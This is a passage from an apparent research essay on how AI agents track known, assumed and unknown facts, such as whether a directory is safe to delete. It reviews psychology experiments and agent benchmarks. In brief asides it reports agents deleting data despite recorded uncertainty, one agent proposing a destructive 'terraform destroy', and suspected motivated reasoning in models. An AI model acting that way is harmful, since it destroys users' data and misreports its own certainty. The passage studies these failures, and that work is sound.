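| Group and hidden branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | Full allowance would give | Hidden failures moved to "other" |
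|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Both student groups attributed most of the hidden failures to the branches they could see. A second study replicated the result, and people who saw shorter trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

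The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved 41 percent of the hidden failures, compared with 16 percent for the students on the same tree. Slovic and colleagues therefore seem harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

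The experiment shows that the groups' answers are inconsistent, but the full-tree answers may also be wrong. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that listing something in detail tends to make it seem more likely. People's estimates for the separate parts usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The students with the full tree may therefore have overestimated the probability of its named branches. An agent prompted with fifty ways a deletion could go wrong might similarly overestimate the danger.

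There is also some dispute about why people adjust so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: the hidden causes don't come to mind.
- Ambiguity: it is unclear which branch a cause belongs to, so some hidden causes may seem to fit under a visible one.
- Credibility: people trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes.

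Trusting the tree's author isn't obviously irrational. If a user tells an agent to make sure no program has the files open before it deletes `tmp_export`, the agent has some reason to think open files are the main danger, though the user may not have thought of the billing job.

### Hearing one side of a case

The students in the fault-tree study might have believed that the missing branches were unimportant. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) made it harder for participants to dismiss missing information this way by telling them exactly what kind of information they lacked. Participants read summaries of six legal cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students, who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually.

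In one case, a union representative was arrested after he refused to stop talking to employees on a drug store's shop floor, and he sued the store for false arrest. He argued that the store had allowed such conversations for three years, while the store argued that the union contract let it restrict them. All participants first read the facts of a case, and the arguments added no new facts. Some participants then read only one side's arguments, and the instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both.

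Participants who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. The gap between the two one-sided groups grew when actors delivered longer arguments on video, with averages of 12.6 and 7.7.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number. People who had read only one side should have given wider ranges, because they were uncertain about the other side's arguments as well as about the jury. Instead their ranges were slightly narrower, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The difference in width is small, so the study shows that people didn't become less confident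 when evidence was hidden, but not that they became much more confident.

In the last experiment, half the participants said, before predicting, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the gap between the two one-sided predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from not thinking about the other side, and much less from a low opinion of it. Sixty percent of these participants also said they would be more confident after seeing both sides. So people often know that missing evidence should lower their confidence, but don't apply this to their own predictions.

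Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked people directly whether they had enough information. ScienceBlog reports that 1,261 Americans took part online and read about a fictional school that lacked an adequate water supply and might merge with another school. South Seattle Emerald's *When Do We Have Enough Information to Make a Decision?* (2024) reports that one group read three arguments for the merger, another read three against it, and a control group read all six.

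The two groups that read half the arguments thought their information was about as adequate as the control group thought its own was, and considered themselves just as competent to decide. But their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read. They also expected most other people to decide as they had.

The participants knew nothing else about this school and had no reason to care about it. The Psychologist suggests repeating the study with topics that people already know about or have strong feelings about. People in an online survey may also reasonably assume that the researchers gave them all the information they needed. That assumption can't explain Brenner and colleagues' results, because their participants knew they were missing one side.

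### Asking people what they don't know

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, tested a more general prompt. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers measured overconfidence as

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average stated probability} - \text{share of answers correct}$$

In one study, 254 students chose among four possible answers. A group given no prompt was overconfident by 23.5 percentage points. A second group first wrote down two missing pieces of information that would help them decide, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about car engines, and was overconfident by 15.5 points. A third group wrote down two reasons why a different answer might be right, a standard remedy for overconfidence, and was overconfident by 17.2 points.

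Difficult questions can make people look overconfident even if their errors are random. For the next study, Walters and colleagues therefore chose two-answer questions at random from a large database. The 250 participants were much less overconfident to begin with, so how overconfident people are depends a good deal on the questions. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while listing reasons for the other answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4.

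Listing unknowns lowered people's confidence more than the other remedy did, and the researchers describe it as more effective, but the difference in overconfidence between the two remedies wasn't statistically significant in either study. The researchers also report that the prompt lowers confidence only on subjects where people are overconfident. On average, overconfidence fell by 8.5 points on those subjects and by 1.3 on the others, but the difference between the two kinds of subject narrowly missed statistical significance.

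Listing unknowns didn't significantly improve the answers themselves. A participant who realised they didn't know what a CX-5 was had no way to find out during the experiment.

The prompt can only help with unknowns that the person is able to recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 war. An analyst who knows that such weapons require enriched uranium, but hasn't considered whether Iraq had any, could think of the question when prompted. The researchers call this a retrievable unknown. For someone who doesn't know that uranium matters, the same question is an unretrievable unknown, because prompting couldn't bring it to mind.

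### Where agents resemble the participants

The closest match is between the fault-tree students and an agent that never considers who else uses a directory. Both give a possibility too little weight because nothing they see mentions it. They tend to give it more weight when it is named. The students gave ignition problems a substantial share when the tree listed them, and most of the models in ClosureBench readily answered "unknown" when the prompt named a missing fact and nothing made the record complete.

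General prompts also seem to help both people and agents. Engländer and colleagues found that an agent was more likely to use a planted solution when prompted to consider whether anything it had just seen was relevant. However, that prompt directed the agent to information it already had, while the prompts in the human experiments directed people to information they lacked, so the two results aren't direct evidence for each other.

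If a prompt for unknowns does work on agents, it should be more useful to them than it was to Walters and colleagues' participants. An agent that writes "I don't know whether a scheduled job reads this directory" can search the scheduled jobs. Specific unknowns are much more useful here than general ones, because "I may be missing something" doesn't suggest a command to run. (How a scaffold might keep such a list is a separate matter.)

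A language model can probably retrieve most of the unknowns about `tmp_export`. Its training text often mentions scheduled jobs, shared folders and backups, so it can likely list these hazards when asked. But it might miss a hazard specific to one company, such as an accountant who copies the files by hand every quarter.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Humans and agents may behave similarly for different reasons. Kahneman attributes the human habit to fast, intuitive thinking that makes a story out of whatever information is available. For an agent, the likelier causes are the averaging and early commitment described earlier, and perhaps its training environments. If so, the remedies will differ in part, because developers can change what a model trains on but not how a person grew up.

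The experiments give little support for the idea that an agent is careless because it has no money or reputation to lose. Brenner and colleagues' participants were biased even though they had no personal involvement in either side of a case. Walters and colleagues' students could earn up to $212 for good performance, yet without a prompt they were overconfident by 23.5 points. A personal stake can even make people's judgment worse, by giving them a reason to believe what suits them. Anthropic suspects motivated reasoning in its own models, which suggests that training to complete tasks may sometimes have a similar effect.

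Memory is a more important difference. Slovic and colleagues suggest that poor drivers think they are safe because they remember trip after trip without an accident. An agent usually begins a task with no memory of earlier deletions, so it can't draw on such experience. Training in disposable containers could still lead an agent to treat deletions as safe, but it couldn't cite any of those tasks as its reason. The nearest equivalent to availability is probably reporting bias in the training text, which may shape a model's expectations much as news coverage may shape people's estimates of how common murder is.

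Agents are also far easier to study than people, because a researcher can read everything in an agent's context, remove one line and run the agent again from the same point. Psychologists can't make a juror forget an argument, so they need separate groups of people. The context shows what information the agent had, but not which parts of it affected the decision.

### Running the experiments on agents

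No one seems to have run these experiments on agents and then let the agents act on their judgments. In a version of the fault-tree study, researchers could ask a model to divide 100 harmful deletions among six causes, such as scheduled jobs, open files and missing backups, and a seventh category for everything else. They could then repeat the question in a fresh run with three causes removed from the list and measure how much the number assigned to "everything else" rose. They should also let the agent work on a server where one of the removed causes is present, and record whether the agent checks for it.

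To test how agents handle one-sided evidence, the researchers could prepare a directory that shows signs of both disuse and use. For example, nobody has changed its files for a year, but a job's configuration names it. In one group of runs, the agents would see only the file dates, in another only the configuration, and in a third both. The researchers would also tell the agents in the first two groups that a colleague had collected evidence on the other side. If the agents allowed for the missing evidence, those in the first two groups should be less certain than those in the third about whether the directory was safe to delete.

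Asking an agent how likely it is that somebody uses the directory alerts it to that possibility, and in Brenner and colleagues' last experiment a single question removed more than half of the bias. In some runs, the researchers should therefore not ask for a probability and should record only whether the agent checks the directory before deleting it.

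## Keeping known, assumed and unknown facts apart during a task

An agent may ask whether a scheduled job reads `tmp_export`, then run thirty more commands before it deletes anything. By then it needs to know whether it found the answer, how, and how long ago. In theory, it could track this with a belief state, which it would update after every action and observation. Nobody can compute a belief state for a real server, but the update formula shows what a simpler record has to approximate.

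### The belief update

Let *b(s)* be the probability that the agent gives to state *s* before it takes action *a*. It then receives observation *o*, and its new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here *T* is the probability that the environment moves from *s* to *s'* during the action, and *O* is the probability of observing *o* if the environment ends up in *s'*. The sign ∝ means that we then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

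Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that `tmp_export` is in use and a 90 percent chance that it is disposable. There is a 2 percent chance that somebody starts using a disposable directory before the agent checks, and a directory in use stays in use. The agent then searches the scheduled jobs for the directory's name and finds nothing. Such a search finds the name 80 percent of the time if the directory is in use, and 1 percent of the time if it is disposable (because a forgotten job that no longer does anything still contains the name).

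1. The transition comes first. The chance of "in use" rises to 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.118, and "disposable" falls to 0.882.
2. Multiplying each by the probability of finding nothing gives 0.118 × 0.20 = 0.0236 and 0.882 × 0.99 = 0.8732.
3. Dividing by their sum gives 2.6 percent for "in use" and 97.4 percent for "disposable".

If the search had found the name, the chance that the directory was in use would have been 91 percent. The agent could conclude that no one uses the directory only if the search never missed. Making the local closed-world assumption means setting the 0.20 in the second step to zero.

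Under the formula, the result of a check also becomes less reliable over time. If the agent works elsewhere for ten steps and learns nothing new about the directory, the transition term alone raises the chance of "in use" from 2.6 percent to about 20 percent. A real directory's status would usually change more slowly, but the chance would still only rise.

### From a distribution to a record

The example has two states because it involves only one yes-or-no fact. Each further fact doubles the number of states, as in contingent planning, so no scaffold could list the states of a whole file system. Sampling a few states avoids this problem, but the agent also needs *T* and *O*. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) points out that a language-model agent facing a new task knows the possible states, the transitions and the observation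 probabilities only partly or not at all.

In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the formula assumes a fixed set of states, but terminals and browsers return only text. Which differences count as different states depends on the goal. Two directories of equal size are interchangeable for an agent measuring disk use, but not for one choosing which to delete.

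One method has the agent build its own states. Before each action, the agent writes a sentence describing how the world should look afterwards. That sentence joins the state only if the next observation confirms it. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget and other limits, the method met 97.4 percent of the hard constraints, 14.8 percentage points more than the comparison system. But an agent deleting `tmp_export` would probably write "the directory is gone and the disk has free space", and the next observation would confirm it. Because the method checks only what the agent intended, it would miss the billing job unless the agent had written a sentence about it.

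A record for the server therefore also needs entries for things the agent has not confirmed. It could use three labels:

- **Known**: a command's output established the fact. The entry names the command and the time.
- **Assumed**: the agent is relying on the fact without having observed it. The entry gives the reason.
- **Unknown**: the fact matters to a planned action, and the agent has not settled on an answer.

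The table shows four facts at three steps. At 14:02, the agent has seen the disk report and the top-level listing. By 14:05, it has looked inside `tmp_export` and searched its own account's scheduled jobs. It then compresses archives elsewhere until 14:40, when it is ready to delete.

| Fact | 14:02 | 14:05 | 14:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What `tmp_export` contains | Unknown | Known: three old logs (`ls -la`, 14:05) | Assumed: still three old logs |
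| Whether a job in the agent's own account names it | Unknown | Known: none does (`crontab -l`, 14:05) | Known: none does (`crontab -l`, 14:05) |
| Whether a job in another account names it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether a backup exists | Assumed: yes, as is usual | Assumed: yes, as is usual | Assumed: yes, as is usual |

Other accounts can write to `tmp_export`, so a listing from 35 minutes ago no longer establishes what is there, and the scaffold changes the first entry's label to "assumed". (The softbot's expiry times served the same purpose.) The second entry keeps its label because normally only the agent's own account changes that list of jobs. When the agent lists the directory again, it finds a fourth file, `billing_input.csv`, written at 14:31. It now has to correct the entry and withdraw any conclusions it drew from the old one, such as "nothing here is worth keeping".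 It can do this reliably only if each conclusion is stored with the entries it is based on.

A record like this lists what to do before deleting: search the other accounts' jobs and find the backup. Its separate rows for the two kinds of job also stop the agent from turning "none of my jobs names it" into "no job uses it". The record doesn't show whether the risk is 2.6 percent or 20 percent.

### Several guesses about one hidden fact

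An entry marked "assumed" holds a single guess. Where a wrong guess is expensive, the agent may do better to keep several. Tang, He and colleagues, in *Tru-POMDP*, did this for a household robot in simulated kitchens, which receives vague requests such as "prepare the kitchen for a party" and can't see inside closed cupboards. It works like this:

1. A language model proposes sets of objects that might satisfy the request, each with a confidence score.
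2. For each set, it proposes where the objects should go.
3. For each object the robot can't see, it proposes several places where the object might be, again with scores. Multiplying the scores along each path gives a weighted list of complete guesses about the kitchen and the user's aim.
4. A planning program chooses the next action by considering all these guesses together.
5. After the action, the program removes every guess that the new observation contradicts. If the weight of the remaining guesses is too low (below 0.3, for example), the model generates new ones to make up the difference.

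The last step handles a poor list of guesses, which the ordinary update would hide. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that `tmp_export` holds only logs, a 25 percent chance that it holds old downloads, and a 15 percent chance that it holds a customer export. It lists the directory and sees a CSV file that is consistent only with a customer export. The ordinary update would raise that guess from 15 percent to 100 percent. Tang and colleagues' method treats the low remaining weight as a sign that the list of guesses was poor. It keeps the customer export at 15 percent and gives the other 85 percent to new guesses, which might include billing data.

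Tang and colleagues tested their planner on 300 tasks. When a task involved three or more unknown objects, two standard methods that choose actions without explicit guesses succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, or about 40 percent with more detailed prompts. The planner did better than both methods, even with the detailed prompts, but did markedly worse when limited to its most likely guess. When the model had to produce the whole list of guesses at once, however, it did worse than with a single guess.

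The kitchen is an easier setting than a server because opening a drawer is harmless and shows the robot everything inside. On a server, an agent can list a directory to rule out the possibility that it contains only logs, but the listing can't rule out that the accountant copies these files every quarter.

### The present situation and the rules of the environment

An agent working on a server learns some facts that are true only for a short time, such as which files are in `tmp_export`, and others that will probably still be true next week, such as that the billing job reads from directories whose names begin with `tmp`. The system in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores the two kinds separately. After each task it clears its account of the current situation but keeps its rules, which have the form "if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, then *Y* will follow".

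The agent forms a hypothesis when an outcome differs from its prediction or when an unknown would change its next decision. The hypothesis can guide a plan only after evidence from separate tasks, objects and tests supports it as a rule. The agent narrows or suspends a rule when it finds contrary evidence, and retires it when repeated contradictions leave it without support. It can also run an experiment, but only if the result could change a decision and no established rule gives the answer. It would be sensible to use the same two conditions to decide which unknowns on the server are worth running a command to check.

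In the household game ALFWorld, the system completed 66 percent of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76 percent with GPT-5.4. A version that could not use learned rules completed 43 and 45 percent, respectively. When every method also had a memory of earlier actions, the system's leads shrank to 11 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 with GPT-5.4. In one task, the version without rules tried to cool a mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge, and it never recovered. The full system had learned from examples with bread and lettuce that it has to stand at the open fridge to cool something.

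Wang and colleagues tested how a system handles outdated rules in a grid game where the key that opens a door changes without notice halfway through 40 episodes. When its old rule failed, the system experimented and learned the new one. In new runs it solved 69.6 percent of episodes, compared with 1.3 percent without learned rules. Without the experiments, it did no better than with its original beliefs. This is good evidence about outdated rules, but it doesn't address a directory listing that becomes outdated in the middle of a task.

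Fang and Ke's agent tests its assumptions before it plans, but how much this helped varied widely by model and task. When a simulated robot arm added a constant error to every movement, the agent succeeded in 80 percent of tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, against at most 6 percent for other methods. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22 and 12 percent. In a block-stacking task, testing first didn't help with either model.

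A rule such as "deleting old `tmp` directories does no harm" would be dangerous in a system of this kind. The agent would treat every deletion without a reported error as support for the rule, because it would rarely still be running when a job failed that night. To refute the rule by experiment, it would have to delete a directory that a job still needed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that costly or irreversible experiments would need explicit risk limits or human approval.

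### Training an agent to say when it is unsure

The labels in a record are useful only if they are accurate, and training might make them more so. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained coding agents to write three things before each action:

- a one-sentence summary of what is established and what is broken
- a forecast of whether the tests will pass and the command will finish cleanly
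- the word TRUST or ABSTAIN, depending on whether the agent commits to the forecast

When the action runs a test with a clear result, the result determines the reward. A trusted forecast earns α if it is right and loses γ if it is wrong, while abstaining costs a small fixed amount. To set a target accuracy *q\**, Ge and colleagues choose

$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}$$

With a target of 80 percent, for instance, a wrong forecast costs four times what a right one earns, so an agent that is right 80 percent of the time breaks even by trusting its forecasts. (Because abstaining also costs something, the agent does best to start trusting slightly below the target.)

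The largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 percent during training, and it then fixed 57.2 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A matched agent without the three-part statement fixed 51.0 percent, and one that kept a running summary of past steps fixed 52.4 percent. Forecasting therefore seems to add a few percentage points beyond the benefit of remembering past steps.

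ABSTAIN is close to "unknown" in the record, but the agent carries out the action even when it abstains. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent that abstains or predicts failure drafts three alternatives and runs the one with the most favourable forecast. This raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The approach is reasonable for code in a disposable container, but on a server it would favour whichever command the agent was most optimistic about. The forecast also wouldn't help with `rm -rf tmp_export`, which finishes without an error whatever the directory holds.

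The summary is the part most like a list of known facts, but nothing checks whether it is true, so it receives no direct training signal.

### Checks that never give a verdict

A scaffold could also attach a running check to each assumption. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agent-written programs with such checks. The programs ran without a language model and played arcade games, adjusted the capacity of an online service or compiled daily reports. Each rule in a program declared what it relied on, and a check at every step returned "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. A check raised an alarm if it had returned "contradicted" at least three times and more often than "confirmed".

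The researchers then changed the environments and looked at cases where a program lost more than half its performance. In programs written by Codex, the checks missed 52 percent of these failures in the submarine game Seaquest, 55 percent in another arcade game, 64 percent in the online service and 89 percent in the daily reports. The checks caught all eight failures in a fifth setting. The misses mattered because the failures were usually fixable. When the researchers ran Codex again without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of 169 failures that the checks had missed.

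One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell to zero, but no alarm went off. The alarm rule in effect treated the absence of contradictions as evidence that nothing was wrong, which is a closed-world mistake.

Cao and colleagues found that the missing confirmations were informative. When they also raised an alarm if a check was confirmed unusually rarely or often, the share of failures missed in Seaquest fell from 52 to 15 percent. They had chosen these settings using the same data, but the rule missed only 11 to 20 percent of failures on other Codex programs in three of the settings. A record for a server could likewise flag an assumption that no observation has confirmed for a long time, even if nothing contradicts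 it.

The instructions also affected the results. After the researchers told Codex that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 percent to zero in the daily reports. Three open models given the same explanation still missed between 84 and 100 percent. When the researchers asked Codex for broad coverage, telling it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors raised false alarms in 99.8 percent of unchanged games.

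### Labels that are wrong, lost or missing

If the model labels its own entries as known, assumed or unknown, it can label a guess as known. A scaffold can prevent the crudest cases by accepting "known" only for entries that name a command whose output it has stored, but it can't easily check whether the entry follows from that output. For example, an agent that saw three old logs might write "known: nobody needs these files (`ls -la`, 14:05)". The scaffold would accept this entry if the command ran at that time and its output was stored, even though a directory listing doesn't show whether anyone needs the files.

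A correct label may also disappear when the model summarises earlier text, which scaffolds often have it do when a long task no longer fits in the context. For example, "assumed: there is a nightly backup" could easily become "there is a nightly backup". No one seems to have measured how often this happens. Keeping the record outside the summarised text would avoid the problem.

The record can also be incomplete. If the agent never thinks of the accountant, for example, the record has no row for the accountant. An agent that treats a record without unknowns as permission to delete is assuming that its list of questions is complete, which is the closed-world assumption applied to the record itself.

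*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when unverified work is passed on as if it were verified. Ten coding agents were given 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 real projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

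On average, the agents completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time but only 51 percent of the chains of requests. In 39 percent of the chains, every request passed at its own step without breaking earlier work, which is about the rate expected if each of 20 steps had a 4.5 percent chance of introducing a new mistake. The agents repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed, and requests that began from broken code failed about twice as often as those that began from working code. This is partly because harder requests tend to come together, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the original developers' code.

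Requests built on verified agent code succeeded nearly as often as those built on human code, so agent-written code was not the problem. The agents relied on their own tests, which barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When they reviewed finished work, they judged it correctly only 53 percent of the time.

In each new conversation, the agent treated the existing code as known to work when it was only assumed to. Cuadron and Gupta tested sending the agent an outside message stating only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair. Doing this after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent, and mistakes that the agent repaired no longer harmed later requests. However, the repairs also broke working tests in 3 to 9 percent more of the chains. For the two models tested, naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the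 bare message about three times. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test a record that carries the label "assumed" into later conversations, but this result suggests that such a record should specify which fact is in doubt, not just that something is.

### When a correct belief doesn't govern the action

All of this assumes that an agent with accurate beliefs will act on them. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In the study, the open model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen to move.

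They also tried to measure the gap across 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's belief *b* about the current state from its internal activations, and the value *g* it places on each state from its choices. The gap for action *a* is the expected value lost by not taking the best available action:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[g(\text{next}(s, a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[g(\text{next}(s, a))\right]$$

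The measured gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use the information it had, even though its estimated belief about the grid became less precise. Some of the gap may be error in the estimates, because the estimated values predicted only 45 percent of the model's choices among four directions after reasoning, and 29 percent before. The wall cases are more direct evidence, but there are only three, and the reports came from separate queries.

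Still, they fit Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents often saw planted solutions and didn't use them. An agent could likewise keep a perfect record in its context, ending with "unknown: whether another account's job reads `tmp_export`", and delete the directory anyway.

Other results from Okcu and colleagues suggest that a written record has a better chance of influencing the agent than a belief it never writes down. They added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice of action was correct. The model switched to that action every time when the probability it had given its eventual choice was below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 95 percent. Most of their edits to the model's internal activations had little effect. However, the added sentence recommended an action, while a line in a record only states a fact. The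 model's preferred action also typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, usually well before a decision appeared in the text, so an agent that consults its record just before running the command may do so too late.

A scaffold could enforce the record itself instead of relying on the model to follow it. It could refuse a deletion while any fact the deletion depends on is still assumed or unknown, much as StateMirror can block a command whose assumptions are false. Someone would still have to decide which facts a deletion depends on.

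## Asking the user about facts the agent cannot observe

If the scaffold blocks the deletion of `tmp_export` until the agent has settled every unknown in its record, the agent can settle some of them by running more commands. Others concern people, and the server may hold no evidence about them. Whether the agent should ask the user about an unknown depends on which of three kinds of information is missing.

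One kind of fact the agent cannot observe is what the user wants. The request "Free some disk space" doesn't specify how much, or whether the user would rather pay for a bigger disk than lose old exports. The user may not have decided yet, in which case the agent's question prompts them to decide.

If the agent hasn't observed a fact but could find it by running a command, such as which files a directory holds, it should run the command instead of asking the user, because the user would have to run the same command or answer from memory.

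The remaining facts are ones that only a person knows. Perhaps an accountant copies the files by hand every quarter, or somebody keeps a copy on a disk in a drawer. The agent has to ask about these facts because it can't discover them by running commands on the server.

The agent's permissions also limit what it can find out by probing. An administrator can list every account's scheduled jobs, but an agent with an ordinary account has to ask someone who can. Grigorev likewise needed Amazon's support staff to find the backup that his own console didn't show. If an agent looks for a backup and finds none, it should still ask whether one exists somewhere it can't look.

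### Good and bad questions about `tmp_export`

Suppose the agent lists the directory again and finds `billing_input.csv` next to the three old logs. It could ask the user any of these questions.

| Question | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "What is in `tmp_export`?" | The agent can find out with one command |
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | The user has to guess which facts matter |
| "Can I delete `tmp_export`?" | The user may say yes knowing only the name |
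| "`tmp_export` contains `billing_input.csv`, written at 14:31 today. Does anyone still need it, and is there another copy? If you aren't sure, I'll leave it and look for space elsewhere." | The user learns what the agent saw, and the answer could change what the agent does |

"Can I delete `tmp_export`?" asks for permission rather than information, but it is a tempting question because a yes seems to settle the matter. Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` based on the same false belief that led the agent to propose it. The last question gives users a chance to notice a mistake and makes it easy to say they don't know.

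*SWE-Clar* (2026), a study of agents that build software from incomplete client requirements, similarly instructs its agent to inspect the existing material first, then ask focused questions about what it observed instead of sending a general questionnaire.

### Studies that make the request vague

Most research on clarification tests whether agents ask what the user wants. *ClarEval* (2026) takes complete programming exercises and removes details or makes the wording vague. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions. *CONTRA* (2026) also studies gaps in written requirements, and reports that models often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves whether to ask. An agent could do well on all of these and still never ask who uses a server, because a request like "delete `tmp_export` to free disk space" is clear even without that information.

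Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask for clarification when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of three film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When asked to answer the question, they requested clarification at most about 5 percent of the time.

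These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The other prompt also asked for an answer, and a wrong guess about a film does no harm.

The models asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages, which is more worrying for agents. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat such passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A directory listing might affect an agent similarly, since it is relevant text that doesn't indicate who needs the files, but nobody has shown this.

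### HERA: hiding a fact that a probe would reveal

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request the same and changes the environment. In one task, a team plans outdoor work in Los Angeles and must postpone it if the temperature reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40 percent or winds may exceed 20 mph. In one version, the forecast gives 93°F, no chance of rain and winds of up to 10 mph, so the work can go ahead. In the other, the chance of rain is unavailable. An agent that read the missing number as zero would make the closed-world mistake. The agent should report the rest of the forecast and abstain from deciding whether the work can go ahead.

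Luo and colleagues improved the scaffold without changing the model. In each of six rounds, a program generated new pairs of tasks aimed at the agent's current weaknesses, and a coding agent revised the scaffold's prompts, memory and control logic in response to failures. They tested the revised scaffold on 60 new pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna. Correct abstentions rose from 61.7 to 83.3 percent, and completion of the feasible tasks rose from 68.3 to 76.7 percent. Adding an instruction to abstain had, alone, raised abstentions to 68.3 percent but lowered completions to 63.3 percent.

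The same scaffold raised the rate of correct abstentions by an average of 15.3 percentage points across 19 other models, though it roughly doubled the typical cost. The six rounds of new weaknesses may not have been necessary. A simpler method, which generated tasks only from the original scaffold's failures, handled both versions correctly in 73.3 percent of the pairs, compared with 70.0 percent for the full method, a difference of two pairs.

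*AgentAbstain* (2026), a related benchmark, counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstaining. It doesn't count stopping silently or carrying out the critical action while expressing doubts. By that standard, an agent fails if it deletes `tmp_export` and adds that somebody may have been using it.

HERA doesn't test whether agents notice facts that only a person knows, because Luo and colleagues require a reason for abstaining that the agent's tools can reveal. For example, the weather tool explicitly marks the chance of rain as unavailable, but no tool on the server marks the accountant as missing.

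### Ask2Decide: hiding facts that only a person has

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent plans things like delivery routes and nurses' shifts from a clear request and incomplete records. A simulated staff member, the operator, has the missing facts, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00 today. Some of these facts were never recorded, and others changed after they were recorded.

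Tang and colleagues calculate how much each hidden fact matters. Let $\ell$ be the loss of a plan, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody can carry out. The regret of not knowing fact *h* is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\ \text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\ \text{with } h)\}$$

which is the worst-case loss of the safest plan *x*. If one plan is best whether or not *h* holds, the regret is zero and asking about *h* can't improve the decision. Most facts that matter have a twin that sounds just as important but has zero regret. In one task, an early return for vehicle 1 changes the best plan, while an early return for vehicle 2 does not.

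Some facts about the server are like this too. For example, if the agent is going to move the files to a second disk anyway, it no longer matters much whether another copy exists.

The table shows the results on 43 tasks. The operator could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Last plan impossible to carry out |
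|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When Tang and colleagues supplied every fact at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of first plans were impossible. So the models could usually solve the planning problem, but they didn't get the information they needed when they had to ask for it. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask about. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on one group of larger tasks, it learned 37 percent of the relevant facts.

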